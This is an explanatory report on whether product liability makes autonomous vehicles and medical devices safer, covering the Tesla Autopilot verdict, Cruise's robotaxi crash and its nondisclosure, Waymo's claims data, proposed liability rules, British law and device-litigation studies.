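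*Banner* may be a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because a federal court hearing a claim under Florida law has to follow that law. But the evidence about missing crash data could help them distinguish their case from it. According to CBT News, their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, blames the reckless way Tesla deployed its system and misrepresented what it could do, and says the crash was no indictment of autonomous vehicles in general. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with no entries after the July briefs.

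### Other Autopilot cases

Tesla had won before by blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a victim outside the car. Jurors may feel less sympathy for a driver who misused a system than for two people standing beside a road, but one verdict for each side is not enough to establish a pattern.

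The driver's conduct will remain central. In 2026, the NTSB investigated a crash in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the agency's finding that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. McGee had pressed his by no more than 20%, and the two sides agreed that Autopilot was still at least partly engaged. Tesla has a much stronger argument that Autopilot was not in control when the driver floors the pedal.

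### What Tesla changed

Tesla has changed Autopilot since 2019, but its main documented safety change came before the verdict, and regulators seem to have prompted it more than the lawsuit did. NHTSA found that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla responded with recall 23-838. Cummings testified that the recall remedy would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash, because it would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. Tesla's one-week suspension was in place by the time of Bloom's order in June 2025, so the jury's award cannot have caused it. The lawsuit had been running since 2021 and may have added some pressure, but the evidence does not separate its effect from the regulator's.

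It is also unclear how well the recall worked. NHTSA opened a second investigation to find out and noted 20 crashes in cars that had received the remedy. Without the number of miles these cars had driven, the count cannot show whether crashes became less common.

Tesla made less progress on operating limits. Bloom's order records that even after the recall, the company did not restrict Autopilot to the kinds of roads it was designed for. Neither the safety board's recommendation of such limits nor the plaintiffs' years of arguing for them in court had persuaded Tesla to adopt them.

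The verdict's effect on the name "Autopilot" is harder to assess. Autoblog described Autopilot as "rebranded" in its report on Bloom's February 2026 ruling. The verdict may have contributed, since the plaintiffs had used the name against Tesla, but NHTSA had already called it misleading and noted that other carmakers generally used more cautious words such as "assist". The Washington Legal Foundation says in a brief supporting Tesla that the company continually refined its warnings and studied how drivers behaved with Autopilot, but this does not show that the lawsuit prompted the work.

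Tesla could also benefit from a change in Florida law. Senate Bill 1616, filed by Senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but Leek can file it again in the next session. Electrek reports that a Tallahassee firm recently began lobbying for Tesla on liability for driver-assistance systems. If a similar bill passed, carmakers would pay for less of the harm from future crashes without having to make their cars safer.

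## Driverless taxis, where no human is driving

Liability should be better at preventing crashes with driverless taxis than with driver assistance. In *Benavides*, Tesla could blame a driver who had dropped his phone and stopped watching the road, but a driverless taxi has no driver to blame. One company typically trains the software, runs the cars, supervises them remotely and chooses the streets they serve, so the firm that pays for a crash is also the one best placed to prevent it.

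The record of two American services only partly supports the idea that liability makes driverless taxis safer. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street, but the damages it paid had little to do with its closure. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but nobody has shown that the threat of lawsuits is the reason.

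### The Cruise crash

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a crash in San Francisco on the evening of October 2, 2023, from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by engineers. An empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. While she crossed the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

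The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The engineers calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had braked at that moment. Instead, it sped up slightly and sent its first braking command about half a second later. It hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her. Cruise later said that its car "unavoidably struck her".

The car then stopped, but its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over and reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop. It set off again after about a twentieth of a second and dragged the woman for 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the car never identified a person underneath. It finally stopped because it detected a wheel slipping, which her body had caused. Otherwise it might have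 continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

The engineers found no hardware or software failure. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, and stranded Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked traffic in San Francisco. Koopman suspects that criticism of these incidents influenced the design. If so, this was a familiar kind of alignment problem, in which the developer trained or programmed the car to clear the road and it did so when that was dangerous. The obvious fix was to make the car wait for a remote operator after any collision. Better tracking would also have helped, since the software in effect lost track of a pedestrian whom its sensors had just detected a few feet away.

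### Why Cruise closed

By 3:45 the next morning, a message on Cruise's internal chat said that the car had moved with the woman under it. More than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew this by the time the company spoke to regulators and reporters. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact. It tried to play the full video for federal officials, but technical problems cut off the part showing the dragging, and no employee mentioned it. Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, although it gave the agency the full video on the day of the first report.

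California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. On November 2, Cruise described the dragging to NHTSA in a written report and recalled 950 vehicles. Eleven employees who had dealt with regulators, including the chief executive, left the company, which then cut 24% of its workforce.

Cruise's direct payments over the crash were modest, totalling between $10 million and $14 million. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement requiring a safety compliance programme. NHTSA imposed a further $1.5 million civil penalty,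 according to Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*. By comparison, IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis* puts GM's total spending on Cruise at nearly $10 billion. When GM (2024) stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, it expected to save more than $1 billion a year, so the payments equalled at most about five days of those savings.

The order of events also suggests that liability mattered less than regulation. The DMV stopped the service three weeks after the crash, while news of the settlement came out seven months later. Koopman argues that poor disclosure, more than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Quinn Emanuel reached a similar conclusion, but Smith (2024), a law professor who reviewed its report, notes that Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.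 Blaming bad communication also makes the engineering look better, but the DMV cited an "unreasonable risk to public safety" as well as the missing footage.

GM did not mention the crash in its announcement. It attributed the decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* connects the decision to the losses and the suspension. Most likely, regulators stopped the service, lost trust made restarting slow and expensive, and GM then decided the business was not worth the cost.

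The internal messages in Quinn Emanuel's report suggest that Cruise stayed silent mainly for fear of bad press, though a company that expects a claim also has a reason not to volunteer damaging facts. Either way, the incident complicates the argument that liability brings out information. Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of lawsuits makes companies test products, monitor them after release and reveal what they find. But the pedestrian's claim ended in a private settlement, and the technical details became public because Cruise needed to win back regulators and published the reports it had commissioned.

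### Waymo's insurance claims

Waymo's main evidence on liability comes from research with Swiss Re, a reinsurer, which insures other insurers. The researchers counted third-party liability claims, in which someone outside the policy demands payment for damage or injury. Counting these claims comes closer to measuring crashes where the car was at fault than counting all crashes does. An initial study covered 3.8 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes a larger one covering 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

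The researchers estimated how many claims human drivers would have produced over the same distance, using Swiss Re data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which reviews the studies, notes that the first study adjusted its human benchmark by zip code. The larger study added a second benchmark of newer cars with features such as automatic emergency braking.

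| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 90% |

With only two injury claims, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 72% and 99%, by a standard calculation of chance variation, even if the benchmark of 26 is exactly right. Both claims were also still open. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", since insurers sometimes pay for reasons other than responsibility. Claims could also overstate the reduction, because Waymo's cars record their surroundings in detail, which may discourage people from making weak claims that they would have made against a human driver.

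Crash counts, which do not depend on who was to blame, show a similar pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer reported to the police. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. By June 2026, the total had reached 270 million miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

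Waymo produced or helped produce most of these figures, but an earlier comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used data that companies had reported to regulators or published. It found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was below a human benchmark and Cruise's was well above it. Neither rate was precise, because Waymo had reported about a million driverless miles and Cruise about three quarters of a million.

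Both companies operated in the same city, under the same state's injury law, and had wealthy parent companies that could pay damages, so liability can't explain why Waymo's cars crashed less. Differences in technology, testing and management must account for most of the gap, although liability may have encouraged both companies to be safer.

The amounts at stake in ordinary claims are also small. Waymo had 93 fewer claims than human drivers would have had over the 25.3 million miles. At an illustrative $100,000 per claim, this would have saved $9.3 million over more than six years. GM expected to save over 100 times that amount in a single year by ending the Cruise service. The incentive grows with the fleet, and the same claim rates over 270 million miles would save about $99 million. A single award like the $243 million against Tesla would exceed that, so fear of a rare, very large verdict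 may influence developers more than routine claims do.

### Recalls

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, followed two collisions in Phoenix in which its cars hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software mispredicted how it would move. Both cars made this error because they ran the same software, whereas two human drivers would have judged the pickup's movement independently.

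Waymo corrected the fault with a software update, as it did in later recalls. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a Reuters report on a May 2025 recall of about 1,200 vehicles after minor collisions. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software again because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous but usually injures nobody, so it rarely gives anyone a claim for damages, whereas a regulator can demand a correction before anyone is injured.

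Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, and a report can lead to an investigation within days or weeks. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records an inquiry that began this way. The inquiry covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, although only one child was injured. A lawsuit over the same crash would focus on that child's injury and might take years to reach a verdict.

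### Injury suits and the terms of service

The most detailed recent claim against Waymo involves a passenger's mistake. Bay Area Bicycle Law, one of the firms representing cyclist Jenifer Hanki, says she was riding in a San Francisco bike lane in February 2025 when a passenger opened the rear door of a stopped Waymo in front of her. She alleges that she hit the door and was thrown into a second Waymo that was moving into the lane. According to Futurism, she claims that she suffered brain and spine injuries, that the first car had stopped illegally, and that its "Safe Exit" system failed to warn the passenger.

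Instalaw's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025), filed on Hanki's behalf, alleges negligence, strict product liability and intentional battery. Waymo can blame the passenger, who opened the door, but Waymo chose where to stop and designed the warning. If Hanki won on those points, the company would have reason to train its cars to stop away from bike lanes and to test whether passengers notice the warning. A lock that briefly holds the door shut when a cyclist approaches might work better still, though it would need an emergency override.

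Hanki was not a passenger, so she can take her claim to court, which passengers often cannot do. In *Wilkins v. Cruise*, a Cruise employee was injured while using the service as an ordinary customer and sued for negligence and product liability. A California appeals court sent the case to private arbitration in July 2026. LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026) explains that the app had told users that they accepted its terms by continuing. On a phone, those terms filled about 31 screens, and the arbitration section began on the twelfth. The court also allowed two related GM companies to rely on the agreement.

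Arbitration leaves the legal duty in place but removes the jury and usually keeps the evidence private. This makes a very large verdict less likely, and the risk of one is probably the part of liability that matters most to a company of this size. It also makes it harder for the next victim to learn about an earlier fault. The terms shift risk onto passengers if they reduce what injured passengers recover.

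In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a guide for claimants' lawyers, Cowan (2026) considers Waymo's similar agreement enforceable against account holders. It is less clear whether the agreement covers a guest riding on someone else's account. Bystanders without accounts can go to court. A developer therefore faces juries mainly over harm to people outside the car, which could lead it to protect them more carefully than its passengers. No study has tested whether this happens, and most precautions that prevent collisions protect both groups.

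Cowan advises claimants to include a product claim but to expect negligence to be easier to prove. A negligence claim can focus on the company's conduct, such as skipping a safety inspection, ignoring earlier incidents or supervising remote staff badly. Evidence of a defect is in sensor data, software and design documents that the company controls, some of which it will probably try to withhold as trade secrets.

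A new California law may help victims prove their claims. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to cite the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles* by Sweat (2026), another claimants' lawyer. Before then, they had no driver to cite. A citation gives a victim an official record of the error, but does not by itself prove that the company owes damages.

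### Judging software as a product or as a driver

Product law treats the driving system as an object and focuses on whether it was defective. It is not entirely settled that this law applies to a taxi, because the customer buys a ride rather than a car and, as Sharkey explains, courts have traditionally kept services outside strict product liability. She argues that courts should instead consider whether a technology exposes society to widespread harm, a test that would clearly cover driving software. Cowan advises defining the product as the driving system or its sensors, never as the ride.

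Courts could instead hold the software to the standard of a reasonable human driver. The motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson took this approach in *Nilsson v. General Motors*, which he filed in 2018 after a collision with a Cruise test car in San Francisco. A backup driver was in the car, but Nilsson sued GM for negligence alone, arguing that the car itself had driven carelessly. The parties settled that year, so no court ruled on whether to judge a machine this way.

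Comparing a driverless taxi with a careful human driver simplifies a victim's case, because a lawyer can show a jury the crash and ask whether such a driver would have avoided it, without hiring experts to examine a neural network. The developer would benefit from testing its system on reconstructed crashes and comparing the results with those of attentive human drivers.

The two parts of the Cruise crash show where the reasonable-driver and risk-utility tests give different results. For the dragging, Cruise would probably lose under both. It would probably lose under the reasonable-driver test because the outside engineers who investigated the crash for Cruise accepted that an alert human would have realised something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. It would probably lose under the risk-utility test because waiting for a remote operator was an easy alternative.

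Liability for the first impact is harder to establish. The engineers thought a computer could have reacted in the 0.78 seconds available, but a human could not. Under the reasonable-driver standard, Cruise might therefore owe nothing, even though faster reactions were one of the main reasons for building the car. Under the risk-utility test, the victim could argue that faster braking was a feasible alternative design, but she would have to answer the objection about false braking that Tesla's supporters raised in *Benavides*. She might do better under either test by focusing on the car's earlier acceleration towards a person in a crosswalk, when California law requires drivers to slow down.

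Koopman criticises the engineers for switching between these standards. Their report compares the car with an expert robot to explain its confident acceleration, with a human to excuse its slow braking, and with an immature robot to account for its failure to recognise the person beneath it. A court would need to choose one comparison, or at least stop the defendant from picking the most convenient one for each part of the crash.

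A human standard also gives developers no further liability incentive to improve a system once it drives as well as a careful person. A developer that prevented ten more injuries a year would save nothing in damages if no human driver could have avoided them. The risk-utility test can provide that incentive, but only if claimants can identify the better design and afford to prove that it was feasible.

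### When every harmful failure counts as a defect

A broader product liability rule would treat a harmful failure as a defect in itself. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, thinks the Institute's current definitions could lead courts to adopt such a rule by accident. The ALI Adviser summarises his July 2026 essay, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*.

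Geistfeld says the Third Restatement treats malfunctions, like manufacturing defects, as departures from the intended design. This works for an airbag, which is designed to open when sensors register specific physical conditions. If it stays closed because those conditions did not occur, it has worked as intended, even if someone is hurt. But developers often give an AI system a goal such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from what the developer intended, however good the system is. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax", because it would penalise a company for adding a safety goal it could not achieve every time.

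*Benavides* suggests that courts will not necessarily interpret the law this way. Judge Bloom dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim because the car matched Tesla's design, even though it had crashed. If courts did adopt the broader rule, developers would have reason to prevent any crash that cost less to prevent than to compensate. More worryingly, a company might avoid writing down an ambitious safety objective if lawyers could use it to define a malfunction.

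Geistfeld proposes returning to the 1965 rule in Section 402A, which he interprets as a promise that a product will perform as safely as consumers expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a driving system to eliminate all risk, so a crash alone would not prove a malfunction. This approach would reward developers for measuring and explaining the remaining risks. It suits passengers better than pedestrians, who never see the warning. Its other weakness, already visible in the Tesla case, is that a company can lower people's expectations without making the car safer. The European directive also uses an expectations test, but bases it on what the public is entitled to expect.

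### Testing the whole fleet before release

Geistfeld had proposed a more specific test for cars in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). A court would judge the driving system by its performance across a fleet rather than by one crash. The design would count as reasonably safe if premarket testing showed that the system was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles and the manufacturer warned buyers about the remaining risk. The manufacturer would still pay for crashes caused by malfunctions such as programming errors.

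This threshold gives developers a clear reason to test at scale, and it prevents a jury from condemning a system over one unusual death when that system saves many lives. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would comfortably pass the threshold, while Cruise's early record in San Francisco would not have.

This is hard to prove before release, though. The Swiss Re figures imply about one injury claim per million miles for human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that a new system produces fewer than half as many, a developer would need almost six million test miles without a single injury claim, and many more if there were any. Deaths are much rarer, so showing the same for them would take far longer on the road. Developers would therefore have to rely on simulation and supervised driving, and courts would have to decide how well these predict driverless performance.

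A fleet average can also hide a serious fault. A car that avoids hundreds of ordinary collisions can still drag a trapped pedestrian, and fixing that fault would barely change the average. Cruise could have passed a test based on the fleet average and owed the victim nothing for the design, unless the court called the dragging a malfunction. Geistfeld's rule would work better if the required tests included rare but severe situations and the developer had to repeat them after major updates. Sharkey's emphasis on monitoring after sale addresses part of this problem. Courts have sometimes required makers of medical products to keep testing and warning as new risks emerge.

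### Paying for crashes without a defect

Other scholars would avoid these arguments by making someone pay for automated-vehicle crashes whether or not the software was defective. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that manufacturers compensate people for bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles. This system would replace ordinary injury lawsuits against manufacturers once such vehicles made up 25% of all registered vehicles. Until then, Abraham and Rabin would leave most disputes to existing law.

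Under this rule, a manufacturer would gain from any test that reduced injuries, including injuries that a human driver could not have avoided or that resulted from an accident someone else started. Cruise would have paid for its car's first impact with the woman as well as the dragging. Proving that the Nissan driver was responsible for throwing her into the car's path would not have saved Cruise money, unless it could recover a share of the damages from that driver.

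Ramakrishnan's objection to general strict liability is especially strong here. Waymo estimates that it prevented 841 injury crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo had about 185. Under a no-defect rule, Waymo could have to pay for injuries in all 185, including many that other drivers caused, and would receive nothing for the 841 it prevented. Fares could then rise, pushing some passengers back into more dangerous human-driven cars. A government could offset this by applying the same strict rule to human drivers, but that would be a much larger reform.

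Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed a different payment rule in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Liability would be strict, but the damages would go to the state. Suppose two automated cars from different fleets collide and each suffers $50,000 of damage. If each side pays for the other's loss, the payments cancel out and each is left $50,000 worse off. The crash cost society $100,000, but each side has reason to prevent only half of that. If the payments go to the state instead, each side bears its own $50,000 loss and pays another $50,000 for the other's, so each has reason to prevent the full $100,000 loss.

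In the earlier robot example, testing paid for itself only when the maker bore at least two thirds of the harm, so a half share would be too little, but Shavell's rule would be enough. The rule would reward testing how well a car compensates for other vehicles' mistakes, since neither side could avoid paying by showing that the other was at fault. However, victims would need their own insurance, and because they would have little financial reason to report a crash or gather evidence, the state would have to do that work. The rule also adds no incentive when both cars belong to the same fleet, because the fleet's owner already bears both losses.

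### Britain's insurer-first scheme

Britain has a less radical way to spare victims a dispute over software. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from another party responsible for the accident, such as the developer. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce the payment. The insurer may also limit what it owes a policyholder who made prohibited software changes or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

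The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising vehicles and makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. This makes the reasonable-driver test a condition for entering the market, instead of a question for a jury after a crash. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify important safety information, the kind of conduct that led prosecutors to act against Cruise.

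A person who sits in a self-driving car and could take control is a "user in charge". The Act generally protects this person from prosecution for how the car drives itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car properly signals them to. Autopilot would not qualify as self-driving, because its driver must supervise it constantly. In a taxi with no user in charge, a licensed operator takes on duties that a driver would otherwise have.

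Most of the British scheme is not yet in use. The insurance provisions of the 2018 Act came into force in 2021, but they apply only to vehicles that the government has officially recognised as self-driving, and it had recognised none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. The government planned small pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and full implementation of the 2024 Act in the second half of 2027. Britain therefore has no body of claims to show whether the scheme leads developers to make safer vehicles.

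The insurer's right to recover its payout may also be weaker than it sounds. It can recover only from someone who would have been liable to the victim, so it has to prove the negligence or defect that the victim would otherwise have had to prove. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the developer can use the development-risk defence, and lawyers disagree about whether software supplied on its own is a product.

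An insurer is better equipped for that dispute than a single victim. The cost of experts can defeat one victim's claim, but an insurer with 100 similar claims against the same software can use one investigation for all of them. Its claims records may also reveal a pattern that no victim could see alone. If the insurer pursues the developer, the developer has more reason to investigate repeated small collisions.

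If a taxi company develops its own software and buys its own insurance, recourse would be of little use, because the insurer would be recovering money from its own customer. The incentive to prevent crashes would come from the price of the policy instead. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* addresses one problem in setting that price: a fleet's record in one operating area may not predict its claims in another. This will matter in London, where Waymo is planning to launch. Waymo has arranged for Allianz Partners to help set up its insurance, claims handling and safety research in Europe. If the insurer charges less for a fleet with fewer claims, Waymo will save money by preventing crashes in London, even if no court decides whether its software was defective.

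## How lawsuits changed medical devices

Medical devices offer much better evidence than cars on whether lawsuits change what companies build. Device makers have faced thousands of injury claims at a time, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, has kept decades of records on new products and the injuries linked to them. Researchers can therefore compare what a company did before, during and after a wave of lawsuits. They have found that companies introduce fewer new products while the suits last, and that those products appear to be safer. The evidence is stronger for the slowdown than for the gain in safety.

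### Fewer new products during the lawsuits

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Most serious device claims in the United States go through multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of similar cases from around the country. Galasso and Luo identified 37 such litigations against firms in their sample, covering 215,483 individual cases. They matched each litigation to one of the FDA's narrow product categories, such as pulmonary valves, and checked how often the firm applied to sell new devices in that category.

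The lawsuits involved only 16 of the firms and 28 of the 2,089 categories. But a firm in litigation over a category faced an average of 913 new cases a year, and a typical mass litigation lasted about seven years.

The main estimate comes from an equation of this form:

Y = α + βL + γX + δ + θ + ε

Y is 1 if a firm applied to sell at least one new device in a category in a given year, and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the firm was facing mass litigation over that category at the time. X measures how many injuries and malfunctions people had reported for the firm's devices. δ adjusts for differences between years, θ adjusts for lasting differences between product lines, α is a constant, and ε is everything else that affects Y. After these adjustments, β is the change in the chance of a new application during litigation.

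Without litigation, firms in these categories applied in 37% of years. Litigation lowered that chance by an estimated 15.5 percentage points (β = −0.155), to about 21.5%, a fall of roughly 40%. The fall came quickly and lasted until the litigation ended. Nearly all the litigations involved a settlement, and the few that defendants clearly won or lost had similar effects, so losing in court does not explain the fall. Applications recovered from around the second year after the litigation ended.

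Galasso and Luo found little sign that a lawsuit over one product discourages innovation across a whole company or industry, as critics of product liability have long feared. Other firms selling the same type of device became about 6 percentage points less likely to apply, compared with 16 points for the defendants, but neither group slowed down in neighbouring categories. Defendants became about 5 points more likely to introduce products elsewhere in the same medical specialty. They also filed more patents in the fields under litigation, although matching patents to product categories is imprecise. The main exception in earlier research is that innovation fell across many kinds of implant when lawsuits reached a supplier of implant materials.

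### Why a defendant delays a safer product

It may seem odd that a firm accused of selling a dangerous device would be slower to replace it. Galasso and Luo set out the trade-off in a simple model. A firm has two groups of N customers. Litigation lowers what each customer will pay for the old device, relative to a safer one, by Δ. Each customer who gets the old device also has a probability ρ of joining the lawsuit, which costs the firm K per claim. Developing a safer replacement takes extra research costing R. Litigation makes the firm more likely to replace the device if

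2N(Δ + ρK) > R

Suppose the firm has 10,000 customers. Each would pay $200 less for the old device and has a 1% chance of bringing a claim that costs the firm $50,000. Selling the old device would then cost the firm 10,000 × ($200 + $500), or $7 million, in lower prices and expected claims. Litigation speeds up replacement if the extra research costs less than $7 million and delays it if the research costs more.

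A redesign can look like an admission that the old design was defective, which gives firms a legal reason to wait that the model leaves out. States differ on whether a jury may hear about a redesign, and lawyers advise firms to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit. People in the industry told the researchers that this worry was real. The timing of applications supports them, because applications stayed low until litigation ended, whether it was short or long. If firms had only needed time to develop something safer, new products should have started to appear after a few years, even if the litigation was still going on.

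*Benavides* shows that the worry is reasonable. When Judge Bloom let an expert criticise Tesla for not having had a one-week suspension, she cited the one the company had since introduced. A rule meant to reward safer design can therefore give a defendant a reason to postpone it. Galasso and Luo suggest shortening mass litigation so that firms can return to improving their products sooner.

### The safety of later devices

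The researchers tested in two ways whether litigation led to safer devices. First, they took the devices that a firm introduced in a given year and counted all later reports about them in the FDA's adverse event data, which record malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Second, they searched the titles and abstracts of about 114,000 medical device patents for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure", and classed 6.6% as related to safety.

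| Measure, compared with before litigation | During litigation | After litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Later reports of any kind | about 60% fewer | about 92% fewer |
| Later reports of injury or death | about 75% fewer | about 98% fewer |
| Injuries and deaths as a share of reports | 21 points lower | 47 points lower |
| Chance of filing a safety patent in a year | 3.1 points higher | no clear change |
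| Safety patents as a share of all patents | 1.7 points higher | no clear change |

The figures in the first two rows are approximate because they were converted from estimates on a logarithmic scale. The figures for devices introduced after litigation are also very uncertain. The true fall in reports of injury or death could be from about 36% to nearly 100%.

The larger problem with the first test is that the researchers did not know how many patients used each device. Doctors may have bought fewer of a firm's devices after the bad publicity, which would reduce reports even if the devices were just as dangerous. The share of reports that involve injury or death is a better measure in this respect, because lower sales should reduce minor and serious reports in the same proportion. But this share would also fall if doctors stopped using the devices on their sickest patients.

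The patent test does not depend on sales, but keywords measure safety research only crudely, and many inventions never reach a patient. The increase was also small and ended with the litigation. Galasso and Luo suggest that inventions from the litigation years may have improved later generations of devices. This would explain why the injury figures kept improving after safety research returned to normal.

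Neither test shows that the lawsuits caused the improvement. Recalls and press coverage often come at the same time as lawsuits, and either could push a firm to build safer devices. The researchers adjusted for recalls when they checked the slowdown in new products, but not in the safety tests.

An unusual FDA policy gave the researchers better evidence on the cause of the slowdown. From 1999 to 2019, the agency let makers of certain devices send some of their adverse event reports to a separate, unpublished database, which held 5.8 million reports by the time Kaiser Health News revealed it in 2019. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden reports did not, apparently because claimants' lawyers search the public data for cases. Some firms therefore faced fewer lawsuits for a reason that had little to do with their plans for new products. When the researchers used only this variation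 in lawsuits, they again found that litigation reduced applications. However, their estimates imply that litigation lowers the chance of an application by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible, so they support the direction of the effect but are little guide to its size.

### When federal approval blocks a claim

Some medical device makers face little risk from injury claims because federal law preempts, or displaces, the state law that claimants rely on. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how this rule applied to an injured person's claims.

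During a heart procedure in 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter to 10 atmospheres, above the limit of eight on its label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, claiming that it had designed, labelled and made the catheter badly.

The Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, which takes an average of 1,200 hours per application. After approval, a maker must build the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. The Court reasoned that federal law therefore set specific requirements for this catheter, and that New York's injury law would add different ones if it made Medtronic pay for the same design. Justice Antonin Scalia added that a jury sees the person a device harmed but not the patients who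 benefited from it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to cut back injury suits so drastically.

The ruling bars most of the claims that an injured patient would normally bring. A Congressional Research Service report on the case lists strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in designing, testing, making, labelling or selling the device. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules, because the state is then enforcing the federal requirement rather than adding to it.

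Preemption generally does not protect makers of devices that use the much more common 510(k) route, which only requires them to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that this review does not block injury claims because it is about equivalence, not safety. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32.

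Most AI-enabled devices, such as software that flags suspicious areas on a scan, have also used the 510(k) route, so their makers usually remain open to lawsuits. Premarket approval would give them more protection but make their software harder to change, because the maker of an approved device needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law does let the agency approve some planned changes in advance.

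Recalls are another check on this software, and they do not require an injured patient to prove anything in court. The FDA can order a recall, but firms begin most of them voluntarily. For example, a software fault that could make an insulin pump deliver the wrong dose may lead to a Class II recall, the middle of three levels of severity.

### What firms and doctors did after *Riegel*

If the threat of lawsuits affects companies, removing it should affect them too. After 2008, the chance that a firm faced mass litigation over a device type that required premarket approval fell by about 3 percentage points compared with high-risk 510(k) devices, according to Galasso and Luo. The lawsuits that remained no longer had a measurable effect on new products, possibly because claimants had switched from alleging design defects to alleging manufacturing defects, which a firm can fix without a new design.

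*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after the ruling, relative to approvals in low-risk ones. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had been keeping some high-risk devices off the market. It is unclear whether this left patients better off. Some of the new devices may have helped people who had no good alternative, while others may have been products that companies should have worried about selling.

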